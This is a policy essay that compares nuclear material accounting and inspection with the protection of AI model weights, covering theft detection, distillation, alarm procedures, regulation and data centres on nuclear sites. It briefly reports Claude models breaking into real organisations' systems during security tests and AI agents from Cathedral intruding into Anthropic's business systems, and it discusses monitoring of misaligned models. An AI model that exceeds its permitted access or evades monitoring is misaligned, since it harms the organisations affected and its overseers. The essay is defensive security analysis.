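Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed for the same reason. A fast theft, which might use 10,000 servers that each send a small piece of the file, is over before anyone can react. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the company time to respond. If it takes many months or years, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of the weights. On this view, caps slow thefts enough for monitoring to catch them, and monitoring pushes thieves into leaks so slow that they may not be worth the trouble.

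Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly reshuffle a model's artificial neurons to hinder a thief who steals the weights gradually. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect the model's answers, provided that all their connections move with them. Pieces stolen before and after a shuffle don't fit together until the thief works out how to align them, which may take more access or more outgoing data. Plutonium stolen at different times can be combined without this step.

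### What no register catches

Some losses don't involve the weights file. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a better model's answers, which it can get as a customer. The new model has different weights, and so a different fingerprint. Nobody uses a key without approval, and all the traffic is explained as answers to a paying customer. Someone who buys a billion tokens receives 2 GB, a thousandth of the day's traffic in the example above.

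In this case, the useful record is of each customer's queries. RAND suggests limiting the number of queries from one set of credentials, starting at SL3, although a determined buyer can open many accounts to get around this limit. Thiergart and colleagues go further and list a model's outputs among the assets that need protection, because others could use them for distillation. A company can protect the outputs of a model it keeps to itself, but selling access means giving them to outsiders.

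Know-how is even harder to account for, and it is very valuable. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026, improved methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model can be used immediately, but a thief with the necessary chips and engineers can use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards.

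Weights have what RAND calls a "size defense", but insights often don't. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a 200-word description of a new idea would take about a hundredth of a second to send. The same idea may exist in code, slides, messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it, so there is no single item to register.

RAND proposes dividing the knowledge into compartments. At the lower levels of its scale for protecting insights, research teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. From the third level, the compartments become formal, with code words and lists of the people allowed into each. Those lists are the nearest equivalent to a register of copies, but they record people instead of storage locations. At the fourth level, a lab would also plant deliberate errors to trace leaks. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, and some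 staff might live on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth the harm to research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams.

Some entries on the lists could never be deleted, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. RAND notes that some insights are useful for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them or something better comes along, while others may stay valuable for years. A lab that can tell the two kinds apart can reserve its strictest compartments for the few insights that will last.

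## Who checks the rules, and what happens after an alarm?

A plant has to convince the NRC that its accounting will work before it can get a licence to handle five formula kilograms or more. Inspectors then visit regularly, and the plant has to report alarms that its staff can't explain in time. AI companies write their own security plans, which no outsider has to approve, and they have to report few of their alarms to anyone outside the company.

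### Approval and inspection

The applicant writes a "fundamental nuclear material control plan", which describes how the site will meet the detection targets and how long its staff may take to resolve an alarm. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the site to have the approved plan running when the licence is issued. A new plant must also take a physical inventory every two months, instead of every six, until it has done at least three and the NRC has formally accepted its performance. A company with experience of process monitoring can ask to switch to the six-month schedule earlier.

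The rule that keeps accounting independent of production matters most during an alarm, because a production manager whose line has stopped has a strong incentive to explain the alarm away. Independent assessors review the whole system at least every twelve months and record what management did about the previous recommendations. The site arranges this review itself, so the NRC also sends its own inspectors. The NRC says they normally come every six to twelve months, and sooner after an incident. They check whether the site follows the regulations and its own plan. A serious violation can lead to a fine or to an order that restricts, suspends or revokes the licence.

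Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to test guards with mock attacks at least every three years at the sites it selects, which include power reactors and Category I fuel plants. The value of a mock attack depends on keeping the targets secret, which the guard contractor at Y-12 didn't do.

### One alarm, step by step

In the earlier example, the alarm for the process step goes off at 4.2 kilograms. Suppose a test shows 5.6 kilograms missing. Because the estimate is above five kilograms, section 74.57 of the regulations requires the plant to stop the related processing until it has finished the planned investigation, unless stopping would make the cause harder to find. A continuous process can run for another 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records or the arithmetic. The plant also has 24 hours to telephone the NRC's operations centre and report that it has started the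 investigation.

If the test had shown 4.5 kilograms, the alarm would still have gone off, but work could have continued, and the staff would have had as long as the approved plan allows to resolve it. If they hadn't resolved it by then, they would have had 24 hours to call the NRC, or until the next working day if a weekend or holiday intervened. With a plan that allowed five days, the NRC might first hear of a theft more than a week after it happened.

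If someone steals exactly five kilograms, measurement error puts the estimate below the five-kilogram line half the time. In this example, about 45 percent of such thefts would set off the alarm without stopping work or requiring an immediate call.

Staff can close an alarm by finding a clerical or computing error that clearly caused it, identifying some other cause, or establishing that no material is missing. If material is missing, they work out how much, return it to its place if they can, correct the records and, where appropriate, change the system. If a thorough investigation can't explain an inventory difference that the NRC classes as major, the facility shuts down completely, does a clean-out and takes a new inventory.

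The site must also be able to check quickly whether an alleged theft is real. General Electric needed that ability at Wilmington in 1979, when its manager learned of the missing uranium from an extortion letter. An AI company could easily receive a similar letter.

### The Energy Department checks itself

The Department of Energy owns the weapons laboratories and writes most of their security rules. Its position is therefore closer to an AI company's than the NRC's is, because the NRC doesn't own the plants it inspects. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the department had still not fully carried out an insider-threat programme it started in 2014.

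The department was missing seven required measures, according to a summary of the findings by HSToday, a homeland security news site. Independent reviewers had already given the department nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but it didn't formally track what it did about them. The NRC's yearly assessments are supposed to prevent this. The department had also split the programme between two offices. The programme's senior official worked in the security office, while the Office of Counterintelligence, which reported separately to the energy secretary, analysed and responded to incidents. The budget had no dedicated money for the contractor-run sites, where most of the sensitive work takes place.

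The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations and set out plans to address them. In February 2023 the secretary also ordered officials to bring the department's scattered efforts into one framework. The order is weak evidence that the problem is being fixed, because the programme's strategic plan for 2017 to 2020 had the same goal. Reviewers blamed the failure to meet it on organisational barriers and a lack of support from senior leaders. An AI company could quite easily have the same problem, since its security team sees the computer logs while managers and human resources staff hear about grievances.

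### What the law requires for weights

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies to adequately protect their most capable general-purpose models, and the infrastructure those models run on, against attack. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to keep an internal register of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights, to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and to check the backgrounds of people who can read or change them. Signatories may instead use other measures that achieve the same ends. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act itself.

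California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. They have to follow it, but no state official has to approve it. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but as signed, it counts the theft of weights as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a company's best model without triggering that provision. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

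| | NRC, Category I plants | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | NRC, before work starts | None in advance; the Commission receives it | None; the company publishes it |
| Routine inspection | Every six to twelve months | None; the Commission can demand information and test models | None |
| Deadline for reporting a theft | One hour after discovery | Five days | 15 days, if someone is hurt; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
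| Strongest penalty | Loss of the licence | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation |

The US federal government has no equivalent of either law. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies can decline to take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer came ten days later. The government can therefore stop a company overnight, but it has no routine way of checking whether the company's security is good. The NRC, by contrast, can choose between sending a warning letter and closing the plant, and it has usually inspected the site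 within the past year.

Congress has several bills to consider, and Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on a rival bill, the Frontier Act, that is stronger in some places and weaker in others. He doubts that passing it would clearly be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Poor security would rarely meet that standard, since a weakly guarded model is dangerous well before anybody can show that a theft is imminent. Anthropic promised to change the wording on state law, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

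### Outside reviews of Anthropic

The nearest thing to an inspector at an American lab is METR, the evaluator whose staff member attacked Anthropic's agent monitoring early in 2026. It has since reviewed several parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

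Jurkovic and colleagues did a desk review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. The review also had little to do with theft by people. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts weight security in an appendix to the section on misaligned models, as one of four kinds of control that might block such a model. Nobody has published an inspection of whether an Anthropic engineer could steal the weights.

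Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, as reported by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the first results, discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judges that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed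 one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to the labs, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, is another possible check because it can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web raised the question in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

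Even a checker without authority can be useful, because preparing records for an outside reader can expose gaps in internal checks. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems after being told they were in a simulation. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search, of 481 million transcripts, then found no others of similar severity.

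### Cathedral's test

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral directed its AI agents at Anthropic, and they found a way into the company's internal business systems in under twelve hours. They got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral says the agents reached data including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

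Anthropic hadn't commissioned this test, but it has a standing programme under which outsiders may probe its systems and report what they find. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

The two sides agree on the main facts. Anthropic confirms that the agents entered a limited set of systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records, but says they reached no customer conversations, source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. These details come from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. Alex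 Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who read the draft report for the Post, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Both sides had something to gain. Cathedral sells security to the US government, has raised $160 million, and was founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency while the administration and Anthropic were on bad terms. An unnamed senior official told the Post they were shocked that anyone could so quickly break into a company holding something close to nuclear weapons-grade material. The agents broke into the company but did not reach the model weights, so the comparison overstates the breach. The break-in still matters for insider threats, because a foreign intelligence service that knew the staff's salaries and private complaints would have a good idea of whom to approach.

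In an NRC exercise, the agency decides what the attackers may do and writes the official account of the results. No outside body did this for Anthropic and Cathedral, so the public has to rely on a dispute in the press, and neither side has an incentive to publish details that embarrass it.

### An alarm procedure for weights

A lab could adapt most of section 74.57, using the signals that accounting for weights can produce. The deadlines would have to be shorter because nobody can recover a stolen copy.

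| Signal | What stops at once | Who hears, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| A key use that no approved job explains | That key, and all exports of weights | Security and the keeper of the register, within an hour; the government within 24 hours if still unexplained |
| Unexplained outgoing data above a tenth of the smallest useful copy | The enclave's outbound link | The same people within an hour; the government within 24 hours regardless |
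| A stray copy | Access to the disk that holds it | The keeper of the register the same day; the government if outsiders could have read the disk |
| An outsider's claim to have the weights | Nothing until staff have tested a sample | Security, within an hour |
| A confirmed theft | All exports and permission changes | The government within an hour, then any partner that hosts the model |

The second row corresponds to the five-kilogram line. If a quarter-size version of a 1 TB model (250 GB) is worth stealing, the limit is 25 GB. A thief using all of a 1-megabit-per-second cap would take more than two days to send that much, and one using all of a 10-megabit-per-second cap would take less than six hours. In both cases, nine-tenths of the file would still be inside when the thief reached the limit.

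The internal alert should reach two people in different teams at the same time, because the first person to see it might be the thief. A lab also shouldn't copy the NRC's allowance for weekends, since an insider could wait for the weekend.

An alarm is harder to close at a lab than at a nuclear plant, because recounting the copies can't rule out a theft. A lab can close an alarm only by finding its cause, so more of its alarms would stay open and reach the government. Record-keeping errors would add more alarms. With the 663 key uses a week in the earlier example, one faulty record in a thousand would produce about 34 alarms a year. That would be bearable, because machines that already hold the weights could keep serving customers, and if each alarm took two hours to clear, exports would stop for a total of about three days a year.

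It is less clear which part of the government an AI company should call after an alarm. In the United States, the FBI investigates espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but its agents wouldn't know whether a company's explanation of an unexpected key count made sense. When a nuclear site reports an alarm, the NRC's operations centre can ask inspectors who have read the site's plan and seen the building.

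### Would rules freeze a changing field?

The usual objection to regulating AI security is that the technology changes faster than regulators can update the rules. A law written in 2023 might have required measures that were pointless by 2026, and companies would have spent money on compliance instead of defence. Anthropic dropped its own fixed lists of controls for a similar reason.

Part 74 mostly avoids the problem, because it specifies what a plant must be able to detect and lets the plant choose the method. The requirement to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a sudden five-kilogram loss dates from 1987, and plants could adopt the better instruments and computers developed since then without waiting for a new regulation. Some requirements are more prescriptive, such as signed documents for every transfer between custodians, but those are the least likely to go out of date.

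A target for weights could take the same form, for example a 95 percent chance of noticing within a day that a tenth of the smallest useful copy has left. Outside testers could check this by trying to smuggle out dummy files of random numbers. The company would have to catch 59 in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it catches at least 95 percent of attempts like those. But a thief who knows which dummy files the company catches will try something else, whereas errors in weighing uranium don't adapt to the test. The testers would need to keep inventing methods, and their results would be little evidence of whether the company could catch a state with better ones.

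Regulators also need more expertise to enforce targets than to enforce a checklist. An inspector with a checklist only has to see whether a lock is there, but NRC staff must judge whether a plan will achieve its detection rate. Six METR staff couldn't do that for every lab, and a government agency would need years to hire enough people who could.

Requiring approval could still delay a company that rebuilds its clusters every few months, if it had to wait for permission each time. The NRC's licensing rules partly address this problem by letting a site change its accounting plan without prior approval if the change doesn't make the plan less effective, though the site must report it afterwards. The company is the first to judge whether a change meets that condition, so this works only if inspectors come often enough to catch its mistakes.

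## What should a site with both nuclear material and weights do?

A site that holds both plutonium and model weights can use the same fences, guards and medical reviewers for both, but it should use separate people and computers to control access to each. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, has faced this problem since May 2025. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived that month with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the most capable models in the world.

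### o3 at Los Alamos

The delivery followed an agreement from January 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised a model for Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

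Scientists first used o3 for many kinds of research. The lab moved Venado to a classified network during 2025, and in late August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there on national security work, such as studies of how plutonium ages. The move cut off scientists whose unclassified projects depended on Venado.

Users question o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT, so they don't need access to the weights file. The Los Alamos computing complex that holds the weights also holds magnetic tapes of nuclear data too sensitive for any accessible network, so the lab already keeps two valuable stores of information close together without connecting them.

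The complex has space for two more supercomputers. Mission will run only classified work from 2027, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Vision, for less sensitive science, should follow in 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026). By then o3 will be very old. Plutonium stays useful to a thief for thousands of years, but a model may be out of date within a year or two. A lab that wants current models will therefore have to take in new weights and destroy old ones repeatedly.

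### Data centres on or beside nuclear sites

The Energy Department also wants private companies to build AI data centres on its land. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and invited proposals for four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Savannah River, in South Carolina, made about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026), and still stores surplus plutonium. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons complex, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there for a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply. NNSA (2026) says the selection isn't a final award and that any deal must pass security evaluations.

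The Department of Energy is cleaning up a closed uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus on part of the site, with completion expected in 2031. In August, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had turned down the proposals it received for Oak Ridge, at least for now, to concentrate on Paducah and a similar site at Portsmouth, Ohio.

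The campus beside Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles its nuclear weapons, is a private project outside the plant's fence. Its developer, Fermi America, wants to build four large reactors there to power data centres. The NRC has accepted part of the licence application, but Cleanview, a company that tracks data centre projects, lists construction as largely stalled, with no tenant, after the chief executive and finance chief left in April 2026 (*Fermi America (Project Matador)*). Fermi said in May that work was on schedule and promised a tenant and a new chief executive within 90 days (Bloomberg Government, *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days*, 2026).

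Data centres beside power reactors already exist. Amazon, for example, bought a campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 2024. More could follow at the "nuclear lifecycle" campuses that the Energy Department is planning. These would mainly manage nuclear waste but could also include fuel processing and nuclear-powered data centres, according to Cohen (2026), *Idaho, Utah among finalists for nuclear waste, nuclear technology sites*.

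| Site | AI project | Latest status | Nuclear material at or beside the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Running on a classified network since 2025 | Plutonium |
| Savannah River | 1 GW commercial data centre | Lease talks since July 2026 | Plutonium |
| Idaho | Commercial data centres on up to 100,000 acres | Applications closed in November 2025 | Highly enriched uranium fuel |
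| Paducah | 1.8 GW commercial campus | Developer chosen; completion due in 2031 | Remains of a closed enrichment plant |
| Oak Ridge | Two parcels offered to developers | Proposals turned down for now, August 2026 | Weapons uranium at Y-12 |
| Beside Pantex | Private campus with four reactors | Reactors not yet licensed; construction stalled in 2026 | Nuclear weapons |
| Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma | Possible data centres at waste campuses | Host agreements being drafted, December 2026 | Spent fuel, if the campuses go ahead |

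### Whom the nuclear staff rules cover

At a weapons laboratory, the Human Reliability Program covers work with Category I material or nuclear explosives. Venado's administrators need a clearance because the network is classified, but looking after weights doesn't require certification under the programme. They would need certification if they could read files on that network about weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments.

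On leased federal land, the programme covers the tenant's staff only if their work takes them close to Category I material. Otherwise, the security of the weights depends on the tenant's screening and any conditions the government writes into the lease.

The NRC requires background checks and drug tests for people who may enter a nuclear power plant unescorted, so a technician who works only in a neighbouring data centre doesn't need them. Fresh reactor fuel is usually too weakly enriched to interest a bomb-maker, so the NRC's rules for power plants mostly guard against sabotage. If Fermi's campus is built, weapons workers, reactor operators and data centre technicians could work near each other under three different sets of staff rules.

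### Would weight custodians fit the Human Reliability Program?

A site can propose adding other jobs to the programme. Under section 712.10(a)(4) of the Department of Energy's rule, a job can qualify if it has the potential to "significantly impact national security or cause unacceptable damage". The rule defines unacceptable damage as a detonation, the theft or misuse of Category I material, or a serious interruption of work on nuclear explosives. Stealing weights is none of these, so nominating a job because it involves access to weights would have to rely on the effect on national security, which the rule doesn't define. Under 712.10(b), the site's senior federal manager or the official who runs the programme there can nominate the job, and a senior official such as the NNSA administrator has to approve it.

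The wording would probably cover a custodian who could give a rival state a frontier model. But certification might not make the weights much safer, because OpenAI kept its own copies of o3 and a spy could have gone after those instead. The programme can cover contractors, and the rule defines "contractor" so broadly that an OpenAI engineer working at Los Alamos would probably count. But only a manager at a departmental site or federal office can nominate a job, and no such manager runs OpenAI's offices.

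The case for including people in the programme is stronger when a model exists only at the laboratory, because a thief would have no easier copy to steal elsewhere. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before 1992, and Vox reports that the results are now training data for AI at Los Alamos, though it doesn't report that anyone has trained o3 on them. A model trained on weapons data could reveal secrets to whoever ran it. The people who could export such a model, or release the key to it, belong in the programme.

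For an unmodified commercial model, the rule requires the site to ask first whether tighter controls would make certification unnecessary. If no one person can take a copy out, most of Venado's administrators could do without certification. Certifying them all would probably cost little, because Los Alamos already employs the doctors and psychologists needed for the 30 extra reviews. But the programme resolves any doubt against the employee, so a lab could lose a good administrator over a concern that hardly matters for someone who never goes near a nuclear explosive.

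Certification also makes it easier to move between jobs. An employee who moves to a designated job at another site keeps their certification if it is current. The new site adds them to its drug and alcohol tests, gives them local instruction, and keeps the same twelve-month deadline for their next review. A custodian from Livermore could therefore cover for one at Los Alamos, but a spy certified to look after weights could also apply for a plutonium job with most of the screening already done. A site should therefore review anyone who moves from one asset to the other as though they were new.

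The rule on removal also has a gap, because it doesn't cover computer accounts. A supervisor who has doubts about a certified person must bar them from the areas that hold nuclear material, but a custodian barred from the vault could still log in to the enclave from home or another office unless the site's own plan cuts off both.

### Two staff lists for one imagined site

Suppose a laboratory has 400 people certified to work with plutonium. In another building, 30 custodians and system administrators look after a weight enclave. The enclave holds a model that an AI company supplied and a version of it that the lab has trained on weapons data.

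Suppose each of the lab's 430 people has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the illustrative figure used earlier for custodians. If all of them were on one list that let them enter both places, it is about 99 percent likely that at least one corrupt person could reach both assets. With two lists and no overlap, nobody could reach both. Separate lists would also reduce the chance that at least one person with access to the weights is corrupt to 26 percent.

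Some overlap is hard to avoid, because the head of security, the people who run the badge system and perhaps a locksmith have some power over both buildings. If five people do, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 5 percent. The lab should list their names, certify all five, and require a second person from the other building's team to approve any change they make. The list should also include anyone who could give themselves access, such as an administrator who can print a badge for the vault, even if they have never been inside.

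The two lists can still share reviewers, with one medical office assessing both groups and one security office receiving reports about both. This helps because someone from the plutonium building who knows a custodian outside work might notice the custodian's money trouble or an odd question to a colleague.

Guards need to enter buildings in an emergency, so the lab can't keep them out of the enclave entirely. But it shouldn't give them the other things a thief would need, such as accounts on the enclave's computers, keys to the racks, or the combination to the safe that holds the drives. Anyone who guards Category I material is already in the programme, and remains in it during shifts at the enclave.

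### Who owns the weights, and who hears about the staff

Los Alamos involves more parties than an owner and a custodian. The NNSA owns the site, the private contractor Triad National Security manages it, and OpenAI supplied the model. In the imagined lab, the agreement should state that the company owns the original weights and can require the lab to delete them. The version trained on weapons data has to stay with the government, since returning it would give secrets to a company where most staff lack clearances.

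The company that supplied the model will want to know if a custodian comes under suspicion. The Human Reliability Program sends adverse information to the site's own officials, the department's security office and, where relevant, the medical staff. Its rules limit how medical staff can pass on what they learn from a security file. No provision requires any of these recipients to inform the company, and the company doesn't need to know about a custodian's medical history or debts.

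The company needs to know what may have happened to its weights. The lab could tell the company within a day that a custodian had lost access, without saying why, and send it a record of that person's exports and key uses. The company could then search for a theft without learning about an innocent custodian's private life.

The company should also tell the site of any open concerns about the engineers it sends to install or repair the model. The engineers can sign a consent form before the visit, as people in the programme do. If the company won't ask its staff to sign, it can send someone else.

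### Alarm centres and guards

A shared alarm centre would let the same operators notice that an enclave door opened while the vault's cameras were off. It would also let one corrupt operator ignore both. Sites with Category I material normally run two alarm stations so that operators at one can catch what those at the other miss, and both stations can receive the enclave's door and motion alarms at little extra cost.

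Alarms about key counts and outgoing data should go to a separate team that knows the computers, because a guard can't judge whether 664 uses of a key is one more than there should be. The guards and that team should each see when the other has an open alarm, but not the details. If either has one, nothing should leave the other building until someone has considered whether the alarm is a distraction.

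The delay would be manageable for the lab. At the earlier estimate of 34 record-keeping alarms a year, it would hold plutonium shipments for a total of about three days. The hold should apply only to departures, since stopping work inside a plutonium building halfway through a task could create a safety problem.

Guards should defend the plutonium first. A weapon made from it could kill a great many people, and guards can stop the metal from leaving. They can do less to protect the weights, because a thief who plugs a fast drive into a machine holding 2 terabytes of decrypted weights can copy them in less than 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. Cutting the power is quicker than sending guards, and the data in a chip's memory fades soon after.

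The lab can also destroy the decryption key, because the company has other copies of the model. The model trained on weapons data needs a backup at another laboratory, under a different key, so that guards don't hesitate to destroy the key to the lab's own copy.

An attacker might trigger this on purpose to disable the model. The lab would then lose its AI for a few days while couriers brought another copy, which is tolerable. A false alarm at the enclave that drew guards away from the vault would be far worse. The guard plan should therefore set a minimum number of guards who stay at the plutonium building whatever happens elsewhere, and mock attacks should include simultaneous alarms at both buildings.

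### Shared computers

Falsifying nuclear accounts or hiding a theft of weights requires access to the computers that hold the records. If the same administrators ran both systems, one person could hide both a missing can of plutonium and an unexplained use of a cryptographic key. The lab could safely share some physical services between the two systems, but very few digital ones.

| System | Share it? | Condition or reason |
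|---|---|---|
| Outer fence, roads and fire service | Yes | Each building keeps its own inner fence and searches people who leave |
| Electricity | Yes, up to the building | The enclave has its own cut-off switch |
| Badge readers and cameras | Same equipment, separate databases | Otherwise one administrator could add an accomplice to both |
| Login accounts | No | One stolen or forged administrator account would open both |
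| Logs and backups | No | Whoever can edit both can hide either theft |
| Network | No | Only a one-way alarm signal passes between them |
| Staff who repair the computers | No | Repair often requires the same access as administration |

Exit searches also have to differ. The radiation monitor that detected the contaminated gold at Los Alamos in 2009 wouldn't react to a drive full of weights. Guards at the enclave have to look for storage devices, which are small and legal to own, and banning these devices from the building is simpler than deciding which ones are suspicious.

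The lab will probably want to use the AI model on the nuclear accounts, which is reasonable because a model could help accountants estimate how much plutonium is stuck in the equipment or spot a pattern across years of small inventory differences. But the accounts also show where the material is and how large a loss could pass as measurement error. Leonid Smirnov used that kind of knowledge to steal uranium at Luch. If the lab gave the model the full accounts, anyone who could query it might learn these details.

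The lab should copy the necessary data into a separate session that only the accountants can use, and erase the session afterwards. The model should never be able to write to the accounts, because it could then falsify a record, so a person should enter any corrections by hand. The NRC asks whether a site would detect falsification by any one employee, and a lab that uses a model to work on its accounts should ask the same about the model.

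### Receiving and destroying weights

Vox describes the locked cases and the armed escort at Los Alamos, but not how the lab encrypted or recorded the files. The imagined lab could handle a delivery in six steps:

1. The company encrypts the weights under a key that it uses for this site alone, and sends the lab the encrypted file's fingerprint by a separate route.
2. Two couriers, one from the company and one from the lab, bring the drives in sealed cases. Guards meet them at the gate.
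3. Two custodians check the seals and compare the fingerprint on a machine with no network connection.
4. Someone who can't enter the enclave adds the copy to the register, with its owner, location and deletion date.
5. Another courier brings the key inside a tamper-resistant device, and the custodians install it in the enclave.
6. When the lab replaces the model, two custodians destroy the key and shred the drives. The company gets a signed record.

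The lab doesn't return the delivery drives to the company, because a drive that has been connected to a classified network could carry secrets out. If the lab receives two new models a year, it has only a few drives to account for, so tracking them on paper works as well as using software.

Deleting the weights takes more care than deleting an ordinary file, because fragments may remain in backups or on failed drives waiting for repair. The lab can encrypt everything that leaves a chip's memory, so that destroying the key also makes these fragments useless. The lab should shred failed drives rather than return them to the manufacturer under warranty.

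### Is sharing a site worth the risk?

A weapons laboratory's security practices help most when it keeps the model off the internet, as Los Alamos does. Hackers can't reach the weights directly, so the remaining threats are insiders and people who break in, and nuclear sites have decades of practice guarding against both. Staff are already used to searches, escorts and the duty to report. The site shouldn't rely too much on that duty, since missile officers at Malmstrom had it too and kept quiet about cheating on proficiency tests.

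The main drawback of holding both at one site is that a foreign intelligence service gets more from each person it recruits or plants. An agent who fails to get near the plutonium might find a way to the weights, or the other way round. The site may also attract services that would not have targeted either one alone. Separate staff lists make it harder for one agent to try for both, but they can't do much to make the site a less attractive target.

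More outsiders also come to the site. Supercomputers at Los Alamos used to last five or six years and now last three to five, so crews come more often to replace them. Building a commercial campus takes far more people. The department expects about 8,000 construction jobs at Paducah, which is a manageable risk at a closed enrichment plant. The risk would be harder to manage at Savannah River, where the NNSA's *Update on the Savannah River Site Management and Operating Contract* (2026) calls for a new plutonium processing plant by the 2035 financial year. Builders could be working on that plant and the data centre at the same time. Rodney Wilkinson got his mines into Koeberg as a temporary worker while Koeberg was under construction.

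Commercial tenants on federal land get fewer of the benefits of a nuclear site than it might seem. At Idaho, tenants have to find their own power, water and fibre connections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The Department of Energy has historically encouraged tenants there to sign separate contracts for services with the contractor that runs the lab. Unless a tenant's contract includes guards or help with screening, being near a sensitive site would not make its weights any safer. Guards also do little against hackers if the data centre serves customers over the internet.

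The NNSA can still deal with this at Savannah River, because it hasn't signed the lease. It could require a separate gate and fence for the data centre, bar anyone from administering systems at both sites, and make the tenant report a theft of weights to the NNSA as well as to the police. It would also need to settle who pays for the guards. Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma are at an even earlier stage, as they were chosen only this month to begin drafting host agreements for the waste campuses (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). If any of them plans a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel, the agreement should keep data centres well away from it, because material accounting is least reliable at such plants.
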